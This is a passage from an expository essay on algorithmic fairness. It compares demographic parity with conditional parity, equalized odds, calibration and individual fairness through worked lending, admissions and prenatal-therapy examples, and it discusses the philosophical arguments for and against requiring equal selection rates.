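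Wachter and colleagues want courts to decide, case by case, which variables define comparable people and how large a disparity is too large. They argue that these choices may lack democratic legitimacy if developers make them by default. This is a good reason to take the decision away from developers, but courts rule after a system is built, and developers need guidance before they build it.

Another safeguard is to fix the variables before seeing any results. In *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025) developed software that checks a system's decisions while it is in use, so that people can intervene before years of unfair decisions accumulate. Their criteria include conditional demographic parity, with a small gap allowed. Whoever writes the monitor's specification must use background knowledge to name the legitimate factors in advance.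 This prevents a company from looking for a convenient explanation after an alarm, though it could still choose convenient factors when writing the specification.

Even if outsiders decide which variable can justify a gap, the decision-maker can still change the gap's size. Suppose everyone accepts department choice as a justification, and the college then cuts the second department's admission rate from 20% to 10%. It would admit 50 men and 20 women, so the gap would grow from 24 points to 30, and department choice would still explain all of it. Regulators therefore have to examine why admission rates differ between departments as well as whether department choice is legitimate.

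### When injustice shaped the variable

A more serious objection is that an accepted variable may itself result from unfairness. For example, schools may have steered girls away from the subjects that the first department teaches. Žliobaitė and colleagues do not address this case because they assume that all the bad discrimination in the records is direct discrimination by decision-makers.

One reply is to stop accepting department choice as a resolving variable. If it is the only candidate, the college is then back to demographic parity. But department choice may be partly free and partly the result of discouragement, and a resolving variable is either accepted or not. Suppose that without discouragement 50 of the 100 women would have applied to the first department instead of 20. The college would then have admitted 40 women instead of 28, so discouragement accounts for 12 points of the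 24-point gap and free choice for the other 12. Someone who objected only to the discouragement would want to remove half of the gap, and neither demographic parity nor conditional demographic parity does that.

Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller treatment would judge every path separately, but they consider this tedious in practice. It would also require evidence about what women would have chosen, and the figure of 50 used here is invented. So most people will have to either accept the variable, which excuses some injustice, or reject it, which overrides some free choices.

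Another reply relies on Chiappa and Isaac's distinction between unfairness by the college and unfairness by society. On this view, conditional demographic parity applies only to the college, which did not discourage anyone. This seems a good defence against a charge of discrimination, but it doesn't show that the college has no duty to help. A college that reported only its conditional gap would also make the problem harder to see. Reporting the total, explained and unexplained gaps together would avoid this.

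### Explaining every gap away

Conditioning on enough accepted variables can make any gap disappear. If the lender may condition on income, credit history, employment status, loan size and everything else in its model, applicants with the same values get the same score, so the conditional gap is zero, however well those features predict the applicant's group. An auditor who used this test could detect only a model that used the protected attribute itself.

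The obvious reply is that each variable needs its own justification, such as business necessity, beyond being useful for prediction. The list of accepted variables should then be much shorter than the list of features. Language spoken at home might predict repayment, but the lender would still have to explain why it is a fair reason to refuse a loan.

Conditioning on many variables also leaves few people to compare. Makhlouf and colleagues describe an invented employer with seven male and five female applicants, whose model selects 57% of the men and 40% of the women. After conditioning on education and experience, only three combinations include both sexes, and the survey lists two of them. In one, the model selects both men but only one of the two women. In another, it selects the one man and the one woman, and in the third it selects the man and rejects the woman. The other four applicants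 have no one of the opposite sex to compare with, so the criterion doesn't constrain how the model treats them. The remaining eight are too few for the comparisons to establish much.

How the data arose can sometimes settle whether to condition on the outcome. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* compares sources of bias, taking counterfactual fairness as the goal. When the protected attribute affects only errors in the record, as in the earlier example of unreported crimes, counterfactual fairness requires demographic parity, so conditioning on the record would be a mistake. When the attribute and the outcome both affect who gets into the data, the right criterion is equalized odds, which does condition on the outcome. For example, if wealth and illness both make people more likely to have a laboratory test, the two may be linked among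 the people tested even if they are not linked in the population.

These results assume that changing the protected attribute would not change the outcome. That assumption fails at a college where gender affects which department people choose and the department affects their chance of admission. Someone still has to decide whether the choice of department is an acceptable reason for gender to affect admission.

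## Two objections: unfair selection within groups and lost accuracy

Unlike conditional demographic parity, plain demographic parity does not require anyone to decide which reasons for a gap are acceptable, but critics raise two objections to it. First, a lender can satisfy it while choosing very unfairly within a group. Second, when groups repay at different rates, a lender that approves exactly the applicants who will repay cannot satisfy it. Hardt and colleagues made both objections in 2016 and called the criterion "seriously flawed".

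If a decision rule satisfies parity but chooses unfairly within a group, then parity is not enough for fairness, though it might still be necessary. To show that it is unnecessary, we would need an example of a fair decision rule that violates it.

### Three bad ways to satisfy parity

Dwork and colleagues describe three cases in which selection rates are equal but the treatment of individuals is plainly unfair.

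In the case they call *reduced utility*, a minority steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer that knows only the majority's habits looks for people who studied economics. It may hire the same share of both groups, but it gets the majority's most talented people and the minority's less talented ones. The mistake comes from ignoring group membership, so hiding membership from the employer would not help.

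In the *self-fulfilling prophecy*, somebody deliberately selects unqualified members of a group to justify rejecting the group later. Suppose the lender approves 500 people in each group. In group 1 it picks 500 of the 600 who would repay, and in group 0 it picks 500 of the 600 who would not. The selection rates are equal, but every borrower in group 0 defaults, and the lender can cite its own records as a reason to stop lending to that group. Dwork and colleagues mention a milder version at certain firms, where auditors check that enough minority candidates get interviews but the firms take less care to invite the best ones.

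This can also happen without malice. Hardt and colleagues point out that a developer may have little or no training data about one group. If a lender chose well in group 1 and at random in group 0, borrowers would repay all 500 loans in group 1 but only about 200 of the 500 in group 0.

In the remaining case, *subset targeting*, an advertiser shows an advertisement to equal shares of two groups, but picks people likely to be interested from one group and people very unlikely to be interested from the other. For example, if the lender advertises to 100 people in each group, 50 might click in group 1 but only 2 in group 0. Parity holds for who sees the advertisement, yet 96% of the people who click belong to group 1.

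In all three cases, parity fixes how many people the decision-maker selects but not which people. A supporter of parity could add a second requirement, such as approving the highest-scoring people in each group. That would stop a lender from deliberately picking bad risks, but it would not help the employer in the first case, whose ranking of the minority is wrong.

### Treating similar people similarly

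Dwork and colleagues propose a different definition, *individual fairness*, under which similar people must receive similar treatment. For any two applicants x and y,

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) measures how different the two applicants are for the purpose of the decision, from 0 for no difference to 1 for the greatest. M(x) is the treatment of applicant x, which may be random, and D is the total variation distance between the two treatments. For a yes-or-no decision, D is the difference between the applicants' chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

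Lotteries are necessary because the rule would be too rigid without them. Imagine eleven applicants in a line, each 0.1 away from the next, so that the two at the ends are 1 apart. If every applicant were either definitely approved or definitely rejected, neighbours would have to get the same decision, and so would all eleven. With lotteries, the chance of approval can fall by 10 percentage points at each step, from 100% to 0%.

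The lender may choose any rule that meets this condition, and can use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to find the one that minimises its loss. But the lender does not choose the distances. Dwork and colleagues imagine that a regulator would impose them or a civil rights organisation would propose them, and that they would be public and open to revision.

With sensible distances, this rules out the self-fulfilling prophecy. Two people who are equally likely to repay are close together whichever group they belong to, so the lender cannot approve one and refuse the other. It can also prevent the employer's mistake if the distances place the minority's engineers near the majority's economists, but setting the distances that way requires knowing each person's group.

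The distances are hard to find. Dwork and colleagues call justifying the assumption that they are available one of the most challenging parts of the framework, and Hardt and colleagues also doubt that they are easy to produce. Deciding whether an engineer and an economist are alike for a given job is much the same problem as deciding which reasons for a gap are acceptable.

Individual fairness is open to manipulation too, as Räz (2023) proves in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*. One of the paper's techniques reverses the order of people within a range of scores. Suppose the score r is an applicant's chance of a loan, the original scores are individually fair, and the lender changes them as follows:

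- below 0.5, the new score is r + 0.1
- from 0.5 to 0.6, it is 1.1 − r
- above 0.6, it is r − 0.1

No two people's scores end up further apart than they began, so the new scores are also individually fair. But the person who had 0.6 and the person who had 0.5 have swapped scores. If most people with scores near 0.6 belong to one group, the change hurts that group in particular.

### When individual fairness guarantees parity

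A lender that treats similar people similarly may reach demographic parity without aiming for it. Whether it must do so depends on the *earthmover distance* between the groups. If we picture each group as a heap of earth on a map where similar people lie close together, the earthmover distance is the smallest average distance the earth in one heap has to travel to take the shape of the other. It is the same idea as the Wasserstein-1 distance between two sets of scores, but it uses distances between people.

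In the lending example, suppose the distance is 0 between people with the same outcome and 1 between people with different outcomes. The cheapest way to match the groups is to pair each member of group 1 with a member of group 0 like this:

| Pairs | Member of group 1 | Member of group 0 | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Would repay | Would repay | 0 |
| 400 | Would not repay | Would not repay | 0 |
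| 200 | Would repay | Would not repay | 1 |

Under individual fairness, the two people in a pair can differ in their chances of approval by no more than the distance between them. The average distance over all pairs is 0.2, so the groups' selection rates can differ by at most 0.2.

Dwork and colleagues prove that when no distance exceeds 1, some individually fair rule always reaches this limit. Here the perfect model does, with its gap of 20 points. So individual fairness guarantees a small parity gap only if the earthmover distance between the groups is small. If repayers and non-repayers were only 0.05 apart, the largest possible gap would be 1 point. (Parity can still occur when the groups are far apart, since a lottery that gives everybody the same chance is individually fair.)

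### Imposing parity on groups that are far apart

When the groups differ greatly, an institution that wants parity has to impose it. Dwork and colleagues consider a population in which a minority makes up 10%. In a population of 1,000, the minority would have 100 people and the majority 900. Ninety people in each group have low credit scores, and the rest have high ones. A lender plans to advertise better loan terms to people with high scores.

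If the lender must satisfy both parity and individual fairness, it can do little except treat everybody the same, whatever their scores. Parity requires that minority members, nearly all of whom have low scores, see the better offer as often as majority members do. Individual fairness requires the lender to treat similar people similarly, so majority members with low scores must see the better offer about as often too.

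If the lender drops parity, it can discriminate by replacing the less attractive advertisement with a hostile message that drives customers away. In this population, the message would reach 90% of the minority but only 10% of the majority.

The proposed compromise requires parity between the groups and individual fairness within each group, but relaxes individual fairness between members of different groups. The method matches each minority member to majority members, making the matches as similar as possible overall, and gives the minority member the same treatment as those matches. In the lending example, the 400 members of group 0 who would repay are matched to people in group 1 who would repay. Each of the 600 who would not repay has a one-in-three chance of being matched to someone who would. If the lender approves everyone in group 1 who would repay, both selection rates are 60%, and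 no one in group 0 who would repay is rejected in favor of someone who would not.

People in different groups still get unequal treatment. An applicant who would not repay has a one-in-three chance of a loan in group 0 and no chance in group 1. Dwork and colleagues mention one philosophy of affirmative action that would justify this difference, because it holds that the distances don't reflect potential that people lacked the resources to develop. But the method shows that parity is compatible with careful selection within groups. The three cases show conclusively that parity is not a complete definition of fairness, but they are much weaker objections to using it as one requirement among several.

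### Perfect prediction

The accuracy objection is harder to answer by adding requirements. Hardt and colleagues observe that when the outcome is correlated with the protected attribute, parity rules out a model that predicts every outcome correctly. They think such a model "can hardly be considered discriminatory", because its predictions match the actual outcomes.

At the lender, a common selection rate of 50% means at least 100 refused repayers in group 1 and 100 bad loans to group 0. This follows from a general limit. Within any group, the number of bad loans minus the number of refused repayers equals the number of approvals minus the number of people who would repay. The total number of mistakes must be at least as large as this difference, so

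error rate ≥ |base rate − selection rate|

Let p₁ and p₀ be the base rates, E₁ and E₀ the groups' error rates, and s the common selection rate. Adding the two groups together gives

E₁ + E₀ ≥ |p₁ − s| + |s − p₀| ≥ |p₁ − p₀|

For the lender, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 20%, so at least one group's rate is 10% or more. Zhao and Gordon's proof that parity reduces accuracy relies on a minimum of this kind. If the lender is allowed a parity gap, the minimum falls by the size of the gap, so a gap of 5 percentage points would lower it to 15%.

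The limit does not show how much parity reduces the accuracy of a model that already makes mistakes. The model that approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups, has error rates that add up to 40%, already well above the limit. To close its 12-point gap, the lender has to reverse 120 decisions. If the lender knows only the model's yes or no for each applicant, about 86% of the decisions it reverses will have been right, so each reversal adds about 0.7 mistakes on average. The total rises from 400 mistakes to about 486.

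Parity therefore adds about 86 mistakes to this model, compared with 200 for the perfect one. A lender that chose borrowers by lottery would already satisfy parity and would lose no accuracy. When base rates differ, a model that predicts better generally loses more accuracy under parity, which is an awkward property for a fairness criterion. By contrast, a developer can always satisfy equalized odds by making the model perfect.

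### The cost in a study of credit scores

Hardt and colleagues estimated what several criteria would cost a lender, using American credit scores from 2003. They assumed that the lender breaks even on a group of borrowers when 82% of them repay, so one default cancels the profit from about 4.6 good loans. The maximum profit comes from setting the most profitable threshold separately for each racial group. These are the shares of that maximum that the lender keeps under other rules:

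| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everybody, ignoring race | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

*Equal opportunity* is the half of equalized odds that requires equal approval rates among people who would repay.

Parity cost the lender about 30% of the maximum profit, far more than any of the other rules. These figures are historical, cover one kind of lending, and depend on the assumed cost of a default. They also measure profit rather than accuracy or how much loans benefit borrowers.

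The amount a lender loses on a default also affects who bears the cost. Suppose the perfect lender earns 1 unit from each good loan and loses 4.6 units on each bad one. Without parity, it earns 1,000 units.

| Common selection rate | Change in lending | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 bad loans to group 0 | 80 |
| 50% | 100 good loans lost in group 1, 100 bad loans to group 0 | 440 |
| 40% | 200 good loans lost in group 1 | 800 |

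A lender that wanted only to satisfy parity at the lowest cost would choose 40%. It would refuse 200 creditworthy people in group 1, and nobody in group 0 would gain a loan. The "do no harm" condition that Lipton and colleagues discuss does not prevent this, because it protects only the disadvantaged group. Anyone who wants parity to help group 0 must also specify the common rate.

In Lei and colleagues' experiment with photographs of celebrities, overall accuracy fell much less than profit did in the credit study. If the minority is small, even many extra mistakes about its members have little effect on overall accuracy. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) warns that enforcing independence may make a model inaccurate when the data are not independent of the attribute, but the size of the loss depends on the groups, the model and how much each kind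 of mistake matters.

### Why parity conflicts with the other criteria

The conflict between demographic parity and its two rivals follows from simple arithmetic. Start with predictive parity. Everyone in a group is either approved or refused, so

base rate = s × (share of the approved who would repay) + (1 − s) × (share of the refused who would repay)

where s is the group's selection rate. Under demographic parity, s is the same in both groups. Under predictive parity, so are the two shares. Everything on the right is then equal across groups, so the base rates must be equal too. If they are not, the two criteria cannot hold together, even for a perfect model or a lottery.

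Demographic parity and predictive parity can come close to being compatible if predictive parity applies only to the people who are approved. A lender that predicts repayment perfectly and approves 40% of each group might approve only people who would repay. But among the people it refuses, a third of those in group 1 would repay, and none of those in group 0 would.

For equalized odds, let t be the approval rate among people who would repay and f the approval rate among those who would not. Both are the same in each group, so a group's selection rate is its base rate times t, plus the rest of the group times f. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's gives

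parity gap = (p₁ − p₀) × (t − f)

The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or t equals f. If t equals f, people who would repay are no more likely to get a loan than people who would not, so the model does no better than random selection. For the model that approves 80% of repayers and 20% of the others, the gap is 0.2 × 0.6, or 12 points, as before. A model that satisfies equalized odds moves further from demographic parity as it gets better at telling repayers from the others.

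Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove the same result and show what a decision-maker can choose instead. They imagine a bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer study. Of 6,000 experienced workers, a third would repay on time, compared with 10% of 2,000 young workers. The table gives four possible policies, with the figure for experienced workers first in each cell:

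| Policy | Preselected overall | Preselected among those who would repay | Preselected among those who would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% | 30% / 30% |
| B | 43% / 34% | 70% / 70% | 30% / 30% |
| C | 30% / 30% | 70% / 70% | 10% / 26% |
| D | 35% / 35% | 45% / 80% | 30% / 30% |

Policy A satisfies both criteria but is no better than a lottery. Policy B satisfies equalized odds but not parity. Policies C and D each satisfy parity and one of the two conditions of equalized odds. Policy C appeals because it gives people who would repay the same chance in both groups, but the bank studies more than a quarter of the applications from young workers who would not repay and only a tenth of those from experienced workers who would not.

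Bargh and colleagues conclude that anyone who checks for parity should also ask whether base rates differ. An auditor without outcome data may find equal selection rates and miss very unequal error rates, as in policies C and D. They could also find a parity gap where the error rates are equal, as in policy B.

Thorndike proposed in 1971 that selection rates should follow base rates. This rule allows perfect prediction, which demographic parity forbids when base rates differ, but it still conflicts with other fairness criteria. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (Miconi, 2017) compares Thorndike's rule, defined as an equal ratio of positive predictions to positive outcomes across groups, with equalized odds and predictive parity. When base rates differ, a model that satisfies one of these three criteria must violate the other two, unless it is perfect or gives everybody the same answer.

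### Coins and rooms

The argument from perfect prediction depends on unequal base rates. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues that fairness does not require parity even when base rates are equal. In Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), every person randomly receives a coin and then goes at random to one of two rooms. Each coin has a label that gives its chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score, and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Hedden supposes that the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

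| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 12 coins at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 coins at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads, among coins that land tails | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Predicted tails, among coins that land heads | 1 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Coins that land heads, among those predicted heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |

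The algorithm does not use the room to make its predictions, and no other method would predict better. Hedden considers it perfectly fair. But even when half the coins in each room land heads, its decisions violate demographic parity, equalized odds and predictive parity. Of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden examines, the only one it cannot violate is *calibration within groups*. This criterion requires that, in every group, a share x of the people with score x have a positive outcome. It applies predictive parity to scores and also requires the scores to be accurate.

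The criteria fail because room A contains mostly clear cases and room B mostly borderline ones. Hedden draws on the view that a fair algorithm treats borderline cases alike, so that the least promising person it selects is equally promising in each group. Selection rates and error rates also depend on how many clear cases a group has, which on this view is irrelevant to fairness. A lender that used separate thresholds to reach parity would deliberately treat borderline cases differently.

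One fair algorithm that violates a criterion is enough to show that fairness does not require the criterion, so the argument doesn't depend on rooms being like races. Hedden acknowledges that nobody has been oppressed for being in room A and that the room has no influence on the coin.

However, the example is less damaging to parity than it looks, because the assignment is random. With thousands of people in each room instead of 20, the two sets of coins would almost certainly be nearly identical, and so would the selection rates. A supporter could restate parity to allow gaps due to luck. The coin example would not count against this version, but the perfect predictor still would.

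Hedden's conclusion is also about predictions more than decisions. If a fair prediction leads to an unjust result, Hedden suggests changing something else, such as the tax system or the thresholds for each group's scores. Separate thresholds are a common way to reach demographic parity, so Hedden could accept equal selection rates in loans while denying that a gap in those rates makes the predictions unfair. Hedden also allows that a violation of demographic parity may be evidence of unfairness.

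### People are not coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, reply that most predictions about people are based on data about other people, whereas someone can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing that same coin many times. Nobody can release the same defendant a thousand times and count the crimes. To estimate a 50-year-old's chance of dying of cancer within ten years, researchers follow many other 50-year-olds and apply the result to that person.

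Viganò and colleagues think this difference matters morally because predictions that rely on other people's data may infringe a person's right to be treated as an individual, though other considerations can outweigh that right. Such predictions might therefore have to meet extra conditions about the harm of misclassification that the coin predictions do not. Viganò and colleagues claim only that Hedden has not ruled this out.

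Even if they are right, this gives little support to demographic parity. They give equalized odds as an example of a condition that may be necessary. A perfect predictor misclassifies nobody, so there is no harm from misclassification to distribute, but it still violates demographic parity when base rates differ between groups.

### Whether the objections apply only to parity

In *Group Fairness*, Räz (2021) re-examines the arguments by Dwork and Hardt and their colleagues and finds the case against parity "rather weak". One reply is that a decision-maker can also manipulate equalized odds and calibration.

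Suppose the lender approves 80% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would not, in both groups, which satisfies equalized odds. If 80 of the 400 people in group 0 who would repay are over 60, the lender can refuse all 80 and approve the other 320. It also approves 120 people in group 0 who would not repay, and it can choose only younger people for those loans. Equalized odds still holds, but no one over 60 in group 0 gets a loan.

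Calibration permits a worse outcome. The lender could give accurate scores of 1 or 0 to everybody in group 1, and a score of 0.4 to everybody in group 0. These scores are calibrated, because 40% of group 0 would repay. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves all 600 people in group 1 who would repay and none of the 400 people in group 0 who would.

So unfair selection within groups is a problem for group criteria in general, but some are more exposed to it than others. A lender that picks good risks in group 1 and bad risks in group 0 can satisfy demographic parity, but it violates equalized odds because the approval rates among people who would repay are very different in the two groups. The self-fulfilling prophecy therefore remains a stronger objection to parity than to equalized odds.

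On accuracy, Räz replies that perfect models are a special case. A perfect model satisfies equalized odds, but making an imperfect model more accurate does not always make it fairer by that criterion. Suppose the lender starts with the model that approves 80% of people who would repay and 20% of those who would not. It then finds better data about group 0 and approves all 400 people there who would repay instead of 320, so it makes 80 fewer mistakes. Equalized odds no longer holds, because the approval rate among people who would repay is now 80% in group 1 and 100% in group 0. The parity gap shrinks from 12 points to 4.

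This is a good reply to the claim that accuracy and equalized odds always go together. But it does not refute the original objection, because a model that kept improving in both groups would eventually satisfy equalized odds and end with a parity gap of 20 points.

Räz also defends parity directly, arguing that it plays a distinctive role in judgements about fairness. One reason is that parity does not depend on the recorded outcome, which may be wrong.

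### When the record is wrong

A model that perfectly predicts the outcomes in its records may still predict the real outcomes badly. Bargh and colleagues think a lender can reasonably treat repayment data as objective, since the data record whether people paid on time. They are more doubtful about records of past hiring decisions. Even lenders usually learn only whether the people they approved repaid, so their records may be a poor guide to how the people they refused would have done.

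Suppose 600 people in each group would really repay, but the records wrongly count 200 of those in group 0 as defaulters. The recorded base rates are 60% and 40%, as in the original example. A model that matches the records perfectly refuses 200 people who would repay. A lender that somehow identified and also approved these people would satisfy parity and make no real mistakes, but an evaluation based on the records would count 200. The measured loss of accuracy from parity would be due entirely to errors in the data.

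However, parity does not help the lender find the 200 people. To raise group 0's selection rate to 60%, it has to approve 200 of the 600 people recorded as defaulters, only a third of whom would repay. If it chooses at random, about 67 of the new loans will be good and 133 bad, and it will still refuse 133 people who would repay. It then makes about 267 real mistakes, compared with 200 if it had trusted the records. Parity reduces mistakes here only if more than half of the extra loans go to people wrongly recorded as defaulters.

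So biased records weaken the objection about accuracy without removing it. They make the measured loss unreliable, and an apparent loss can be a real gain, but only if the lender can tell which people the records have misjudged. The calculation also assumes that the real base rates are equal. If only 500 people in group 0 would really repay, not 600, approving 60% of each group would produce at least 100 real mistakes, however well the lender chose.

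## When equal rates are morally required

Parity can correct the effects of bad records or add new mistakes, depending partly on how many people in each group would actually repay. The records may not show this, so anyone who enforces parity on moral grounds needs some belief about the people they describe. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, describe two such beliefs, which they call worldviews. According to Hertweck and colleagues, the online demo of AI Fairness 360, a toolkit for auditing models, presents both worldviews to help developers choose a criterion.

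### What the records are supposed to measure

Friedler and colleagues distinguish three spaces. Suppose a college wants to admit applicants with grit, meaning passion and perseverance towards a goal. Grit belongs to the *construct space*, which contains the features the college would ideally base its decisions on. Nobody can observe grit directly, so the college uses a questionnaire, and the answers belong to the *observed space*. The college's admissions decisions make up the *decision space*.

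People who hold the "what you see is what you get" worldview believe that the observed space closely matches the construct space, so they think applicants with very different questionnaire scores really differ in grit. People who believe that "we're all equal" think grit has nearly the same distribution in every group, so they conclude that a large difference between the groups' scores comes from the questionnaire.

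Friedler and colleagues prove that if the groups are equal in the construct space, equal distributions of decisions guarantee what they call non-discrimination: the whole process, from grit to admission, does not distort differences between groups much more than differences within them. Under the "what you see is what you get" assumption, they consider parity unfair, because two applicants with similar grit can get different decisions.

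Biased records alone do not justify parity. Suppose 60% of group 1 and 50% of group 0 would actually repay, but the records show 60% and 40%. The records are biased against group 0, yet equal selection rates would give some members of group 1 a worse chance of a loan than people in group 0 who are just as likely to repay. Parity avoids this objection only if the groups' true repayment rates are equal.

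Friedler and colleagues also allow another reading of "we're all equal". On this reading, the groups may differ in ability, but the decision-maker should treat them as if they did not, because the difference comes from things outside people's control, such as the quality of the local school. They use one axiom for both readings because the mathematics is the same, but the readings are very different morally. Better tests could refute the claim that groups have equal abilities, but not the claim that a college should ignore the effects of bad schools.

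On this second reading, whether equal rates are required depends largely on when in a person's life the decision comes. Friedler and colleagues cite the economist John Roemer, who holds that society should level the playing field up to some point, after which people are responsible for their own efforts and choices. Someone could therefore favour parity in university admissions but oppose it in hiring experienced surgeons.

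### Potential and what happens to it

Hertweck and colleagues think the two readings need separate spaces. They add a *potential space* for what people are capable of becoming, which is fixed at birth or, more exactly, at conception. The construct space then holds the abilities people have developed by the time of the decision.

Groups can then differ for two reasons. *Measurement bias* makes the groups' recorded abilities differ more than their actual abilities do. *Life's bias* gives people with the same potential different abilities, for example because their parents had different incomes and connections. Despite the name, the definition of life's bias does not require the difference to be unjust.

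*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) gives the example of a lender whose records show that women have repaid their loans less often than men. Lenders may have been more willing to let men pay late. Men and women who were equally good at repaying would then have different credit histories, which is measurement bias. Or women may find repayment harder because they are more often single parents. In that case the records are correct and the difference comes from life's bias. Binns argues that if unjust social structures produced the difference, the lender should consider enforcing parity.

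Binns uses such cases to argue that parity and individual fairness do not rest on conflicting principles. Two people may agree that a lender should treat similar borrowers similarly but disagree about whether single parenthood makes a borrower relevantly different. The one who thinks it does not may therefore support equal rates.

### The argument for parity

Hertweck and colleagues develop the moral reasoning behind Binns's example into a general argument, which one can set out in steps:

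1. It is unfair for people to bear costs because of things for which they are not responsible.
2. Nobody is responsible for other people's errors in measuring them, so measurement bias should not affect decisions.
3. Nobody is responsible for the circumstances in which they grew up, so life's bias should not affect decisions either.
4. The groups have equal potential.
5. Without measurement bias and life's bias, the groups would therefore have received the favourable decision at equal rates, and they should receive it at equal rates now.

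Step 3 is too strong, as Hertweck and colleagues point out, because people's abilities also reflect choices for which they are at least partly responsible. They therefore limit it to life's bias that is unjust, which gives this rule:

A decision-maker should use demographic parity if and only if the groups have equal potential and there is either measurement bias or unjust "life's bias".

The case against measurement bias is the stronger of the two because it also rests on merit. If two employees contribute equally but a biased assessment denies one of them a bonus, that employee doesn't receive what they earned. An applicant whose school taught badly may really be less able to do the job, so their complaint has to rest on responsibility alone.

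The argument also requires a reason why the lender should make up for an injustice it did not cause. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* describes one answer, *compounding injustice*. If earlier discrimination left people poor, a lender that refuses them for being poor treats them worse because of a harm they have already suffered. The chapter suggests that decision-makers may sometimes have to discount the effects of past injustice, even if this makes their predictions less accurate.

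This is a good reason for the lender to act, but parity is an imprecise way to do it. With a separate threshold for each group, the people who gain loans are those just below the old threshold. The members of group 0 who were harmed most by injustice probably have the lowest scores, so the lender will still refuse them.

The same chapter distinguishes several views of equality of opportunity, and the argument for parity fits only the middle one well. On the narrow view, a decision-maker should treat people similarly if they are similar now, so a lender that follows accurate records does nothing wrong. On the broad view, society as a whole should let people of similar ability and ambition do equally well, which may be a matter for schools and tax systems rather than for any one lender. On the middle view, which supporters of parity need, a decision-maker should treat people alike despite their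 present differences if those differences come from past injustice or misfortune.

### Which differences are unjust?

The rule does not specify which kinds of life's bias are unjust, and theories of justice disagree on this. *Luck egalitarians* hold that inequalities are unjust when the people affected are not responsible for them and institutions could have prevented or redressed them. For the philosopher John Rawls, inequalities that arise from unequal natural talents and motivation are just if they are not influenced by social class at birth and if institutions give the least advantaged members of society the best possible prospects.

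Applied to possible explanations of group 0's lower repayment rate, the theories give these results:

| Explanation | Luck egalitarianism | Rawls |
|---|---|---|
| Poor parents could not afford good schooling | Unjust | Unjust |
| Members freely chose lower-paid work | Just | Just, under fair institutions |
| Members have less natural talent for well-paid work | Unjust | Just, under fair institutions |

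Hertweck and colleagues note that the theories agree about many real cases, and that present-day American society would count as very unjust under both. In the last row, natural talents differ, so the groups do not have equal potential and the rule does not call for parity. Yet luck egalitarians also consider undeserved differences in talent unjust. They would need another argument for why a decision-maker should correct for bad schooling but not for bad luck at birth.

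The row about free choice raises a different problem. Individuals with the same potential may choose differently, but it would be odd for whole groups with the same potential to differ in their average choices unless something had influenced them. If the members are not responsible for that influence, luck egalitarians should call the resulting difference unjust.

Hertweck and colleagues reply with two cases of just differences. Reading bedtime stories to children may raise their measured intelligence, and some people think reading to them is never unjust, even if the habit is more common in some cultures than others. If a genetic disease is more common in one population, spending more to detect and treat it there is a form of life's bias, but clearly a just one.

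Neither case would persuade a luck egalitarian who believes in equal potential. Luck egalitarians would reject the judgement about bedtime stories because no child chooses its parents, and the disease example works only because the groups start with different potential. Anyone who combines luck egalitarianism with equal potential therefore comes close to demographic parity's assumption that every link to the protected attribute is unfair. This is probably the assumption's best moral defence, but it does not cover every link. If group 1's applicants repay more often only because they are older on average, the gap need not be unjust, because the members of group 0 will grow older too.

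People who accept some differences as just face a problem with mixed causes. Suppose the groups have equal potential, and the recorded gap of 20 points has three sources:

- 5 points come from lenient treatment of group 1.
- 10 points come from discrimination by employers.
- 5 points come from choices that nobody objects to.

The rule requires parity because measurement bias and unjust life's bias are both present. But removing only the objectionable parts of the gap would leave a gap of 5 points. Hertweck and colleagues do allow a decision-maker to enforce parity partially, but for the sake of competing goals such as profit or saving lives. Partial enforcement would also suit a gap with mixed causes, if someone could estimate how much of the gap each cause produced.

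### Prenatal therapy

Hertweck and colleagues then reject their own rule, using one counterexample for each direction of "if and only if". To show that injustice does not always require parity, they imagine a severe disorder that is present at birth, causes great pain and drastically shortens life. Everyone starts with the same risk, so the groups have equal potential, but the risk rises if the mother breathes certain pollutants during pregnancy. Discrimination has kept many mothers in the green group poor, and they cannot afford to move away from the chemical factories that emit these pollutants. The disorder is therefore more common among green children than orange children, and the difference is clearly unjust.

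An expensive therapy can cure the disorder if doctors treat the mother before the child is born. It leaves the child with migraines about once a month, which is much better than having the disorder but worse than being healthy. A model predicts with perfect accuracy which children will have the disorder, and doctors treat the mothers of exactly those children.

To see what parity would do, suppose there are 1,000 pregnancies in each group, and that 30 green children and 10 orange children will have the disorder without treatment. The perfect model treats 3% of the green group and 1% of the orange group. These are the effects of changing to a common rate:

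| Common rate | Green children | Orange children |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | No change | 20 healthy children get migraines |
| 2% | 10 children have the disorder | 10 healthy children get migraines |
| 1% | 20 children have the disorder | No change |

Every common rate harms someone and helps no one. At 1%, all the harm falls on the group that has already suffered the injustice.

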